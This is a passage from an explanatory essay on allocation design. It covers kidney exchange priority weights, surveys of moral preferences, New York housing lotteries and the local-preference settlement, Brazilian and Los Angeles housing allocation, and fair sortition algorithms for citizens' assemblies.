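on condition that no pair appears in more than one of the chosen cycles and chains, because a donor can give only one kidney. If every transplant has the same weight, the result is the largest possible number of transplants.

Once a programme allows cycles of three, choosing the best set of exchanges is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every large pool. Porter's theory about distrust explains little here, because even a trusted committee would need a computer.

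### Why there is less to fight over

When a deceased donor's kidney goes to one patient, everyone else on the list has to keep waiting. A patient-donor pair that joins an exchange risks much less, because the donor gives a kidney only if the patient gets one. If the computer finds no match, the pair is no worse off.

Early reactions in the United States fit this explanation. When the transplant network asked for comments on a national programme in 2004, all 46 people who replied supported it, according to OPTN. But they were commenting on a concept that didn't yet include any weights they could oppose, because the network had left the details for later.

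Kidney exchange has not won acceptance everywhere, despite the mutual gain. Japan has no national programme, although its hospitals have carried out individual exchanges. The Japan Society for Transplantation found no ethical problem with these exchanges but saw no urgent need for a national system. *Potential of Kidney Exchange Programs (KEPs) in Japan* reports that hospitals abandoned 251 planned living-donor transplants for immunological reasons between 2012 and 2021, and that 66.4 per cent of transplant centres now think the country needs one.

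### When priority costs a transplant

The following example adapts one from Freedman and colleagues, with invented names and points. Four pairs are in the pool:

| Patient | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| Helen | AB | O |
| Omar | O | A |
| Ruth | A | AB |
| Tomas | O | AB |

Helen could take a type O kidney, but she has antibodies against her own donor. Tomas is the hardest to match because he can take only a type O kidney and his donor can give only to a type AB patient. He needs to swap with Helen.

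The programme has two main options. In a three-way cycle, Helen's donor gives to Omar, Omar's donor gives to Ruth, and Ruth's donor gives to Helen. In a two-way swap, Helen and Tomas trade donors. The programme can't do both, because both use Helen's donor.

| | Three-way cycle | Two-way swap |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get a kidney | Helen, Omar, Ruth | Helen, Tomas |
| Weight at 100 points per transplant | 300 | 200 |
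| Weight if Tomas gets 150 extra points | 300 | 350 |

The computer chooses the cycle when the weights are equal, but with the extra points it chooses the swap. Tomas then gets a kidney, Omar and Ruth do not, and one transplant is lost. Any bonus above 100 points has this effect. The bonus therefore sets how many other people's transplants the programme would give up to help someone in Tomas's position, and no medical test can determine that number.

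This trade-off arises because the programme allows cycles of three. If it allowed only two-way swaps, giving some patients priority would never reduce the number of transplants, because any set of swaps that falls short of the maximum can be rearranged to include two more patients without dropping anyone. *Strategyproof Voluntary Pairwise Exchange with Dichotomous Preferences* (Tsukamoto, 2026) studies a rule for two-way swaps that takes patients in order of priority. If patients care only about whether a kidney is compatible, the rule is efficient and strategy-proof, and nobody is worse off for joining. If they also rank the compatible kidneys, no rule for two-way swaps can have all three properties. France, Italy, Sweden and India still use two-way swaps, while American programmes have moved to longer exchanges. Longer exchanges can help more people, but they make the weights more important.

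### How programmes set the weights

The American national programme gives every possible match 100 points and adds extra points for particular circumstances (OPTN 2019). Freedman and colleagues report that these circumstances have included which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient had once donated an organ. They say that committees often set such weights in an opaque and ad hoc way.

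In OPTN's *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* (2015), the network proposed more points for patients whose antibodies rule out most donors and for pairs with difficult blood types. It expected the change to make access more equal and increase the number of transplants. Because programmes run the algorithm repeatedly, choosing Tomas in the example could lead to more transplants over the year if Omar and Ruth can find another match next month and he can't. Whether it does depends on who joins the pool later. Programmes can test this with simulations, but they can't use simulations to decide how much an equal chance for Tomas is worth if the total falls.

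### Hospitals that keep their easy matches

An exchange finds more matches when it has more pairs to choose from, but American hospitals do not have to submit theirs. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) found that hospitals arranged most exchange transplants themselves instead of going through national platforms.

Suppose Helen and Ruth are patients at the same hospital. Helen's type O donor can give to Ruth and Ruth's donor can give to Helen, so the hospital can arrange the swap itself. Both patients then get kidneys, but Omar loses his place in the three-way cycle. If the national programme gives Tomas extra points, the hospital has a stronger reason to withhold its pairs, because submitting them would get a kidney for Helen but not for Ruth.

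Agarwal and colleagues identify two causes. Hospitals take only part of their patients' benefit from exchange into account, and the platforms don't reward them properly for submitting pairs. Most hospitals also have too few pairs to match efficiently on their own. The economists estimate that correcting these failures could increase transplants by 30 to 63 per cent. About 800 American patients a year received kidneys through exchange at the time, according to NBER's *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, so that would have meant roughly 240 to 500 more transplants a year.

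They propose either requiring hospitals to take part or combining a new points system with changes to how hospitals are reimbursed. The points would reward hospitals for submitting pairs that help others. Helen's donor, for example, makes every exchange in the pool possible, so her hospital should earn many points for submitting that pair. A mandate would be simpler, but it would take away hospitals' freedom to put their own patients first. Without one, hospitals can quietly avoid the algorithm, and patients like Omar never learn which matches they missed.

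### Exchanges between rich and poor countries

Roth and Michael Rees, a transplant surgeon at the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, have promoted a further extension called global kidney exchange. A patient and a willing donor from a poor country, who may be compatible but unable to afford surgery, travel to a rich country and join an exchange there. The donor gives a kidney to a patient in the rich country, and the money saved by taking that patient off dialysis helps pay for the visitors' operations and later care.

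Supporters of kidney exchange point to the number of people who now go without treatment. *Ethical Issues in Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* cites an estimate that 96 per cent of kidney patients in low-income countries receive no effective treatment, compared with 40 per cent in high-income countries. Through an exchange, a patient who would otherwise die gets a transplant, and so does a stranger. Supporters also object to comparisons with organ trafficking. In *Criminal, Legal, and Ethical Kidney Donation and Transplantation*, Roth, Marino and colleagues (2022) treat criminality, legality and ethics as separate questions. They describe black-market surgery as performed outside regular medical centres, with poor care and no follow-up. A supervised exchange can avoid those harms.

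Opponents include the group that oversees the Declaration of Istanbul, an international statement against organ trafficking. They argue that a family that can't pay for treatment can't freely refuse, and that free surgery in return for a kidney is close to payment. Organisers would also tend to choose poor families whose donors were useful to patients in the rich country. It may be hard to guarantee the donor's care for decades after she returns home. Some critics also worry about harm to local services, and *Paired kidney donation* raises a similar concern about exchange within Brazil, where inequality is high and a growing deceased-donor programme could suffer.

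Supporters compare the plan with no transplant at all, so they see a large gain for the poor family. Critics compare it with rich countries paying for the operation and asking for nothing in return, and object that the family is giving up a kidney because it is poor. Supporters reply that nobody is offering to pay on those terms. Good aftercare and independent checks on consent would answer some of the objections, but not that the bargain itself is unfair. The argument that everyone gains is stronger when the pairs face similar choices than when their choices are very unequal.

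### Taking the weights from the public

Freedman and colleagues tried to replace weights set by committees with the public's judgements. In surveys in 2016 and 2017, they first asked 100 people online which characteristics a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age had the most support, with 80 in favour and 10 against, though age was an example in the question. Health-related behaviour and general health came next.

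The researchers then described eight imaginary patients who differed in three ways. They were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs. To turn the answers into weights, the researchers gave each patient i a score p(i) so that the predicted chance of a respondent choosing i over j was

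p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

This is called the Bradley-Terry model. The young, healthy light drinker scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer scored 0.236. The model predicts that about 81 per cent of respondents (1/1.236) would choose the patient without cancer. The young heavy drinker without cancer scored only 0.103, so respondents counted heavy drinking against a patient more than they counted skin cancer.

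These scores measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how many transplants they would give up to favor that patient, so the researchers used them only to break ties. Their algorithm first found the maximum number of transplants, then chose the solution with the highest-scoring patients among those that reached it. In the earlier example, it would always choose the three-way cycle.

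In simulations covering five years, the standard and adjusted algorithms each matched about 62 per cent of pairs. The standard algorithm treated all eight types of patient alike, while the adjusted algorithm matched the top-ranked type almost twice as often as the bottom-ranked type. Nearly all the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, for whom kidneys were scarce even within the exchange. Replacing the scores used to rank patients with evenly spaced numbers in the same order barely changed the results. The researchers presented the study as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their scores in a real programme.

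### People who change their answers

This method assumes that people would give the same answers if asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeating choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one choice, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant. Respondents split 53 to 47 per cent on this choice.

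In the larger of two studies, 52 people kept to their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time in easy cases, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time in controversial ones. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. They changed their minds most often when they seemed to value the two patients about equally.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and their answers to repeated questions changed 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models differed more the further apart the sessions were, so some people may have been changing how they decided as well as wavering on close calls.

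Some participants relied more and more on the one or two characteristics they cared about most, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they believed. A designer should ignore the change in the first case and adopt it in the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which it was.

### What simple models miss

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to explain their decisions about who should receive a kidney. A simple model weighs every characteristic and adds up the results, but many participants did not. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others ignored small differences or counted how many characteristics favoured each patient. Four changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgements.

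People also valued the same characteristic for different reasons. Some thought a long wait showed urgent need, some thought it showed how much the patient had suffered, and others thought it was fair to take turns. They might all give waiting time the same weight today but disagree about that weight if a new treatment made waiting less dangerous.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that could include such thresholds and shortcuts. On Boerstler and colleagues' data, these models predicted about 90 per cent of each person's choices. But a standard model that added up weighted characteristics did almost as well, predicting 90 per cent in one study and 89 in the other. Since a model can therefore predict people's choices well without capturing their reasons, accuracy alone is weak evidence that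 a programme has found the values people hold.

Language models can't easily replace a survey. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave kidney dilemmas to models available at the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People departed from the majority's choice in 17 per cent of their answers, while the models compared with them did so in 0.2 to 6 per cent. The models also rarely took the option of tossing a coin. Training them on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's, but they still did not express uncertainty as people do.

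Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that asking people to choose between two patients at a time cannot reveal some values about the whole pattern of decisions, even if everyone answers consistently. Suppose one person thinks younger patients should always come first, while another agrees in most cases but wants at least a fifth of kidneys to go to older patients. Both may choose the younger patient in every pair, and the computer will then learn the same rule from each. The 2007 Dallas meeting on deceased donors' kidneys was largely about such a value, the share that each age group would receive.

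They also argue that forcing a choice hides conflict within a person, who may hold two principles with no settled way to rank them. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided often reduced the number of questions needed to learn their views. They suggest also asking people directly about their principles.

### Can a survey produce an agreed value?

Surveys can still help, because people agree almost unanimously about easy cases and much of the wavering by individuals may cancel out in a large sample. Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether the group's overall judgement was stable. But a larger sample doesn't remove disagreement between people. Some interviewees wanted to favour patients with dependants, while others thought this unfair to people without children. An average of their answers would be a compromise that neither group had proposed, and averaging gives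 neither group a reason to accept it.

Whoever runs the survey also has to decide whose answers count, which characteristics to ask about, and whether to act on the public's dislike of heavy drinkers. Freedman and colleagues made a value choice when they ruled that no patient's score could justify arranging one fewer transplant. That rule is easy to defend, but they never asked their respondents about it, and it would leave Tomas without a kidney.

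## Affordable housing: lotteries and need scores

Kidney programmes have to rank patients, if only to break ties. New York City tries to avoid ranking applicants for its new subsidised flats by giving them random numbers. American cities have mostly scored homeless people by vulnerability instead. New York's lottery led to a lawsuit, lasting more than eight years, about which applicants should have an advantage. The firm behind the best-known vulnerability score withdrew its support for it.

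### From application to lease

Developers build these flats in return for tax breaks or public finance, and the city's housing department, HPD, oversees how they choose tenants. Arnosti and Shi's *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation* explains that each building holds its own lottery. Households can enter as many as they like through the Housing Connect website. After the deadline, the system gives each application a random number. The developer first fills the flats set aside for particular groups, such as disabled people and city employees, and then works through the other applications in order.

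Much of the outcome depends on income rules applied before the draw. In 2018 a building on West 53rd Street in Manhattan offered 102 flats, each reserved for an income band set as a percentage of the area's median. Tenants had to earn enough to pay the rent, so a single person earning $35,000 could not compete for any of the flats without a rent subsidy. At $45,000 she could compete for two studios, and at $55,000 for 14 flats. Urbanize New York's *Housing Lottery Opens for 11 Units in The Bronx, Fordham Heights* (2026) describes a more recent lottery for households earning between $41,700 and $164,900, with one-bedroom flats from $1,025 a month.

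In 2024 the city received about 6 million applications for some 10,000 flats, or about 600 per flat (Amsterdam News, 2026). A household can enter many lotteries, so its chance of getting a flat during the year is better than one in 600. THE CITY (2020) counted 314 eligible applications per flat between 2014 and early 2019, with the most competition for the cheapest flats.

An applicant with a good lottery number still has to complete the paperwork. New York Housing Conference's *Why It Took 2 Years to Rent Affordable Apartments* (2026) follows a Bronx building with 180 flats, 46 of them for homeless people referred by the city.

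| Stage of the lottery | Households |
|---|---|
| Applied | about 70,000 |
| Reached the front of the list | 5,115 |
| Received a request for documents | 3,607 |
| Appeared eligible | 751 |
| Moved in | 135 |

Of the 3,607 households asked for documents, 1,423 did not respond or sent nothing, and 1,433 were ineligible. Another 399 appeared eligible but never supplied their missing documents. Applicants had ten days to send their documents and five more to complete them, yet the building took 27 months to fill.

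The New York Housing Conference campaigns for simpler rules, so it may have picked a bad case, but delays are common. The Real Deal (2026) reports that the typical wait for approval was 142 days in the 2025 fiscal year. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration plans to close every lottery after 21 days and to cut the median time to let a flat from 210 days to under 100.

The draw itself has caused little trouble. Remapping Debate's *Will HPD resist the zombie calls to narrow the housing lottery door* (2026) finds "not a hint" of corruption by the housing agencies, even though its author was the lead lawyer in the suit against the city over the set-asides.

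### Half the flats for the neighbours

Until 2024 the city reserved half the flats in many lotteries for people who lived in the building's community district, one of 59 local planning areas. Suppose 10,000 households apply for 100 flats, and 1,000 of them live in the district. With no preference, every household has a 1 per cent chance. If 50 flats are reserved for locals and everyone competes equally for the rest, locals can expect to win about five of the unreserved flats too. Their total of 55 flats gives them a chance of about 5.5 per cent. The other 9,000 households share the remaining 45, a chance of about 0.5 per cent.

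| Share of flats reserved | Chance for a local household | Chance for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 15% | 2.35% | 0.85% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

As with Boston's walk-zone seats, the order in which the flats are filled matters. If the developer fills the reserved flats first and uses the same random numbers throughout, locals get only about 50 flats. Each local then has a 5 per cent chance of getting a flat, compared with 0.56 per cent for each outsider.

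Local applicants' advantage is greater where they make up a smaller share of applicants. According to Remapping Debate, nearly 97 per cent of applicants for flats in majority-white districts came from elsewhere. If half the flats were reserved for the other 3 per cent, each local applicant's chance of getting a flat was about 32 times an outsider's.

### The case against the preference, and for it

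Three Black New Yorkers sued the city in July 2015. McArdle explains that they had applied for flats in mostly white districts where they didn't live. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Winfield v. City of New York* (2018), they claimed that the preference violated federal and city law by perpetuating segregation and intentionally discriminating.

The segregation claim does not depend on anyone's motives. In a segregated city, a preference for current residents mostly helps white applicants in white districts and Black applicants in Black ones, so it slows change in who lives where. The plaintiffs' lawyers analysed millions of applications and found that, among Black and white applicants, the moves outsiders wanted to make would have reduced segregation three times as fast as those locals wanted.

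They also found that about 85 per cent of households made at least three quarters of their applications outside their own district, and concluded that New Yorkers wanted to move. This is weaker evidence, because most lotteries are in other districts, so a family that would much rather stay still has to apply elsewhere if it wants a flat soon.

The city argued that the preference protected residents from displacement and reduced opposition to new construction. People who feared a new block would raise local rents might accept it if they had a good chance of living there. An official quoted by City Limits said the policy became more appealing as the city's main worry changed from abandoned buildings to gentrification.

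If the city was right, the preference could in principle have helped outsiders too. In the example, they get 45 flats with a 50 per cent preference and 90 with none, so they would gain only if the preference more than doubled the number of flats built. That would be a large effect for one concession to the neighbours, though a rule reserving 15 or 20 per cent would need a much smaller one. The argument about displacement has a different weakness, since a preference for current residents does not help a family that rising rents have already pushed out of the district.

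### A settlement that left the question open

The two sides settled in January 2024. The *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) caps any local preference at 20 per cent of the flats in a lottery, and at 15 per cent for lotteries first advertised after April 2029. The preference can apply only to a flat's first tenants. The city admitted no liability but agreed to pay the two remaining plaintiffs $100,000 each and their lawyers $6.25 million.

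The city must also oppose anyone who asks it for a larger preference. Without the plaintiffs' consent, it cannot seek to change the terms because of displacement, gentrification or the need to win support for new housing, which were its main arguments.

No court ruled on those arguments. The judge approved the settlement's terms without commenting on them, according to THE CITY (2024). *Settlement of New York City Fair Housing case* (Kabat and Kelly, 2024) notes that the legality of local preferences remains unresolved. The settlement has kept the preference low, but it binds only New York, and the court can enforce it only until April 2036 unless a judge extends that period.

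The preference is still a political issue. Remapping Debate's *Cuomo seeks to reinvigorate housing segregation in NYC* attacks former governor Andrew Cuomo over it. A newer dispute concerns applicants' own wishes. In April 2026 a report from New York University's Furman Center, whose lead author used to run HPD, proposed asking applicants which areas and flat sizes they wanted, so that agents would waste less time on uninterested applicants. It also suggested a single citywide lottery in which households would rank buildings, as parents rank schools.

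Remapping Debate replies that people name the neighbourhoods they already know, so asking them to choose would bring back some of the old pattern. It would rather the city told applicants more about unfamiliar areas. It also disputes the evidence of wasted effort, because the Furman Center's "unengaged" applicants include people whose lottery numbers the agents never reached. The dispute is now about whether the city should ask applicants where they want to live, rather than about where they live already.

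### A draw for each building, one draw for all, or a queue

Economic research on housing lotteries gives the Furman Center some support. Arnosti and Shi compare methods by how well they give people flats that suit them, which they call matching, and how well they give flats to those whose alternatives are worst, which they call targeting.

Arnosti and Shi (2019), in *How (Not) to Allocate Affordable Housing*, prove that separate lotteries produce the same results as a waiting list on which anyone who refuses an offer goes to the back. They give Providence, Rhode Island, as an example of such a list. Under both systems, an applicant who has little chance of ever getting another offer will accept almost any flat, so tenants can end up far from their jobs and families.

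A common lottery would give each household the same lottery number for every building. People with good numbers could wait for a flat that suited them, and people with bad numbers would know not to keep applying. If applying costs nothing, a waiting list that lets people refuse offers without losing their place gives the same result.

But a common lottery can do less for people in the worst housing. Suppose Rosa lives in a shelter and would take any flat, while Sam has a tolerable flat and would move only to one of the ten buildings near his work. The city holds 50 lotteries, and each entry has a 1 per cent chance.

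| | Rosa | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries entered | 50 | 10 |
| Chance of a flat with separate lotteries | 39% | 10% |
| Chance with a common lottery | about 25% | about 25% |

The last row assumes equal numbers of Rosas and Sams, the same number of flats, and time for everyone with a good lottery number to find a suitable one. Rosa is more likely to get a flat with separate lotteries because she enters more of them, but she has to take whatever she wins. With a common lottery, she is more likely to get a flat near her children's school.

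Arnosti and Shi think better matching is worth more in New York, because income limits already exclude most people with good alternatives. That is plausible for a single flat, which has a fairly narrow income band, but less so for the whole system, which serves some households on $42,000 and others on well over $100,000. They also cite the economist Daniel Waldinger's simulation for Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which more choice improved matching but worsened targeting, with a net gain worth $1,557 per flat per year. They caution that such results may depend on how economists model need.

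A waiting list favours households that will still be eligible and living in the city years later. Someone who expects to leave soon, or whose income may rise above the limit, does better in a lottery because she could win this month.

In theory, a city can improve targeting by making applications tedious, so that people with little need give up. Arnosti and Shi warn that this fails if the neediest struggle most with the process, for instance because they can't take an afternoon off work. The Bronx building suggests this danger is real. The city referred 189 homeless households for the building's 46 reserved flats, and 139 of them dropped out or failed the checks, mostly because they did not supply documents, even though caseworkers were helping them.

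### An honest draw that people thought unjust

Brazil has unusually good evidence about how applicants judge a housing lottery. Its programme Minha Casa, Minha Vida ("My House, My Life") sold homes to poor families for small monthly payments, with subsidies of up to 90 per cent. In Rio de Janeiro, 712,885 people entered at least one draw between 2009 and 2017, and the city had selected 44,711 of them by August 2017. Rio used the numbers from the national lottery, which officials draw in public from transparent globes.

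For *Benefits by Luck*, Bueno, Nunes and Zucco (2024) interviewed 2,914 housing lottery participants in two phone surveys. One covered 2016 draws whose winners had not yet moved in, and the other covered draws from 2011. Among the losers, 83 per cent said the programme had improved its beneficiaries' lives, but only 45 per cent in one survey and 39 per cent in the other called the lottery a just way to choose beneficiaries.

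Because winners were chosen at random, the researchers could measure how winning affected opinions. Winners were 22 percentage points more likely than losers to call the lottery just in the recent draws, and 5 points more likely in the older ones. People's views of the lottery therefore depended partly on whether they had won, though the smaller gap in the older draws suggests that this effect may fade.

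The researchers also interviewed ten winners and five losers at length. Only two suggested that the draw might have been rigged, and they were repeating hearsay. Critics complained that the lottery ignored who needed a home most, or who would pay the bills and be a good neighbour. One supporter approved of the lottery provided that everyone in it was equally in need, which is close to Broome's reason for using lotteries. Many of the others did not believe that applicants were equally in need, even though the programme had already screened them by income.

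To find out whether people with nothing at stake felt the same, the researchers interviewed a national sample of 2,000 in July 2022. Everyone heard about a housing programme that had too few homes for the poor families it was meant to serve. A random third heard that the government would give priority to the poorest, the sick, the elderly and those living in danger. Another third heard that it would favour those who had waited longest, and the rest heard that it would hold a public lottery.

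| Share who agreed | Need | Queue | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method is just | 81% | 72% | 55% |
| It will choose those most in need | 70% | 66% | 59% |
| The programme improves people's lives | 90% | 87% | 71% |

The lottery lowered people's opinion of the whole programme, which the researchers had not expected. Porter's theory suggests that a mechanical rule should reassure people who distrust officials, but the lottery barely reduced the expectation that people with political connections would be favoured.

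The comparison makes selection by need look better than it is, because respondents heard which sympathetic groups would come first but nothing about the forms, delays and mistakes in identifying them. The researchers accept that people might have answered differently if they had known more about costs and fraud.

### Scoring homeless people by vulnerability

Los Angeles has tried to select people by need. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) explains that, at the time, homeless people there usually answered a questionnaire when they first met an outreach worker or entered a shelter. The questionnaire was the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), published by the consultancy OrgCode. Staff then placed people in a "community queue" for their part of the county.

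The county's policy told staff to direct the people with the highest scores to supportive housing, which combines a cheap home with health care and other services. People with lower scores might get short-term help with rent. Staff matched each home to a person as it became available and never held one for a more vulnerable person who might come later.

In the second version for single adults, scores ran from 0 to 17. A score of 8 or more meant a recommendation for supportive housing, 4 to 7 for short-term rent help, and 3 or less for no housing help. Using emergency services four or more times in six months added a point. A man with 7 points who had reported three uses could therefore qualify for supportive housing by remembering one more ambulance ride.

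Such small differences matter more because the scores appear unreliable. Molly Brown and colleagues tested the questionnaire in 2018 on records from one Midwestern community. They found that scores were not consistent enough between interviews and did not predict who would return to homeless services after being housed.

The scores also differed by race. In 2019 Catriona Wilkey and colleagues at C4 Innovations, a consultancy, studied communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington and found that people of colour scored lower on average than white people. In 2023 reporters at The Markup found a similar gap between Black and white people in Los Angeles. There is reason to doubt that the lower scores reflect lower need, because several of the questions measure need by diagnoses or contact with services. A person who distrusts hospitals, or has never seen a doctor about her depression, therefore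 looks healthier than she is.

Answers depended on trust as well. The questionnaire asked about drug use, selling sex and trouble with the police, and the interviewer was often a stranger. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who interviewed homeless people in Los Angeles for *Automating Inequality* (2018), describes how much they had to disclose to a database shared by many organisations. Some people played down their problems and so lowered their priority. Others learned that describing worse problems improved their chance of housing, and some caseworkers coached clients or repeated the interview once they knew them better. A second interview may well have been more accurate, but it gave an advantage to people with an experienced caseworker, much as Boston's old school rule favoured children whose parents understood it.

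OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase the questionnaire out. In Los Angeles, university researchers worked with the county's homelessness agency on a replacement, which became the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (2022), which the same project helped to fund, uses past records to estimate which kind of help works best for whom, and designs queues that limit waiting times and gaps between racial groups. This approach prioritizes expected benefit rather than vulnerability, and the person who would benefit most from a home is not always the most vulnerable.

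Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the questionnaire with a predictive model in 2020. The model uses county records to estimate a person's risk of going to jail, entering a psychiatric hospital or repeatedly visiting emergency rooms in the next year. Applicants no longer have to describe the worst parts of their lives to a stranger, and coaching can't change the result. But they can't easily check the score, and the model has the least data on people who have stayed away from public services or recently arrived.

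## Sortition: choosing decision-makers by lot

Sortition uses chance to choose who makes a decision, whereas New York's housing lotteries use it to choose who gets a flat. Organisers draw a group of ordinary people by lot, usually called a citizens' assembly, which hears from experts, discusses a public question over several days and recommends what to do. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, cites a count of more than 500 assemblies and similar bodies since the turn of the century.

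Unlike the designers of a formula, the organisers of an assembly leave the main value choice to its members, who have to argue about it and give reasons. The algorithm only selects the members. But anyone who can influence the membership may influence the recommendation, so people can also fight over how the draw works.

### Invitations and volunteers

Ideally, organisers would draw members directly from the population, with everyone having the same chance of selection. In practice, most people who are invited decline. Only 3 per cent of those invited to Belgium's G1000 assembly agreed to attend, and only 7 per cent of those invited to an assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia.

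Recruitment therefore has two stages. Organisers first invite thousands of people at random. In France they dial random phone numbers. In Germany the municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers must sample municipalities before they can sample people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) addresses this problem. Those who accept form a pool, and the organisers then draw the panel from it, subject to quotas such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

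The quotas exist because some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more than others, but they also make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. Suppose 100 people volunteer, of whom 20 have no degree, and a panel of ten needs five people without degrees to match the population. Each of the 20 then has a 25 per cent chance of selection (5/20), while each of the 80 graduates has a 6.25 per cent chance (5/80). In general, members of a group that makes up a share s of the population and q of the pool get s/q times the average odds.

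Invited graduates and non-graduates have the same overall chance of reaching the panel, even though a graduate might call the second draw unfair. If the organisers sent 2,000 invitations, half of them to people without degrees, five of the 1,000 people invited from each group reach the panel. The unequal odds in the second draw cancel out the groups' unequal response to the invitations. They don't make up for differences within a group, where people who enjoy political discussion still take the places of those who don't.

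### Raising the lowest odds

Real assemblies have quotas for several characteristics at once, so a person's odds of being chosen depend on how the organisers combine them. Suppose the panel in the example also needs five young people, and the pool contains 30 young people. A panel of five young people without degrees and five older graduates would meet both quotas. If the organisers always chose panels like that, young graduates and older people without degrees would have no chance of being chosen.

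Older selection methods came close to doing this by accident. They added members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to break a quota later, and nobody controlled the odds that resulted. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, introduced an algorithm called Leximin that controls them. It makes the lowest odds in the pool as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. To do this it builds a lottery between whole panels:

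1. The computer starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and works out the fairest lottery between them.
2. It searches for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, and adds it.
3. It repeats both steps until no further panel would help. At that point the lottery is provably the fairest possible.
4. The organisers draw one panel from the lottery.

In the example, Leximin would use the first kind of panel a quarter of the time and the second kind three quarters of the time.

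| Volunteers | Number in the pool | Places in the first kind of panel | Places in the second kind | Each person's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no degree | 10 | 3 | 4 | 37.5% |
| Older, no degree | 10 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Young graduates | 20 | 2 | 1 | 6.25% |
| Older graduates | 60 | 3 | 4 | 6.25% |

Flanigan and colleagues compared Leximin with an older algorithm on ten real pools from six organisations. In nine of the ten, the older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4 per cent. Leximin raised the lowest chance in that pool from at most 0.03 per cent to 2.6 per cent. In a typical pool, the older algorithm gave nearly half the volunteers a lower chance than Leximin gave anyone. The people with very low chances tended to share particular combinations of characteristics, so the older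 algorithm may have excluded whole groups. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used Leximin for more than 40 panels.

### Lies, dropouts and visible draws

Unequal odds give volunteers a reason to lie. If the organisers in the example took people's word, a young graduate who denied having a degree would raise her odds from 6.25 to about 35 per cent. Leximin raises the lowest odds but sets no limit on the highest, which give people the most reason to lie. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) discusses an alternative called Minimax, which keeps the highest odds as low as possible but may leave somebody else with very little chance.

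Some selected members also fail to turn up. Only 52 per cent of those chosen for the Dutch Civic Forum attended, and a panel can miss its quotas if the people who stay away resemble one another. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to choose substitutes that accounts for this risk. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes a method meant to protect the panel against dropouts while keeping volunteers' odds of selection fairly equal.

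A lottery run inside a computer is also hard to watch. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, showed that organisers can replace it with a list of equally likely panels and lose little fairness. Organisers could publish 1,000 numbered panels, for instance, and draw three digits in public to choose one. An older graduate in the example could count the panels that include her and would find 62 or 63. New York's parents wanted a similar ability to check when they demanded their children's lottery numbers.

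Even a visible draw does not settle which panels go on the list. Leximin typically uses only a few of the possible panels, so two volunteers may almost always appear together, or never. Many different lotteries also produce the same individual odds, and details of the software determine which one the organisers get. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose making every valid panel equally likely instead. Organisers could do this with an easily explained procedure, drawing ten names at random, checking the quotas, and starting again if the panel breaks one. In the example, about one draw in 250 would succeed. With the 20 to 30 quotas of a typical medium-sized assembly, success would be so rare that the organisers might never finish. The paper's algorithm gets the same result faster by counting the ways to complete a valid panel, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection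 problems.

This method makes volunteers' odds of selection somewhat less equal. Older graduates' odds in the example would fall from 6.25 to 5.3 per cent. In return, the researchers found that panels contained a better mix of combinations of characteristics. When they removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, the method's panels were also more likely than Leximin's to meet those quotas by chance. A second version of the algorithm lets organisers set target odds for each volunteer and randomises as much as possible within them.

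### Choosing the quotas

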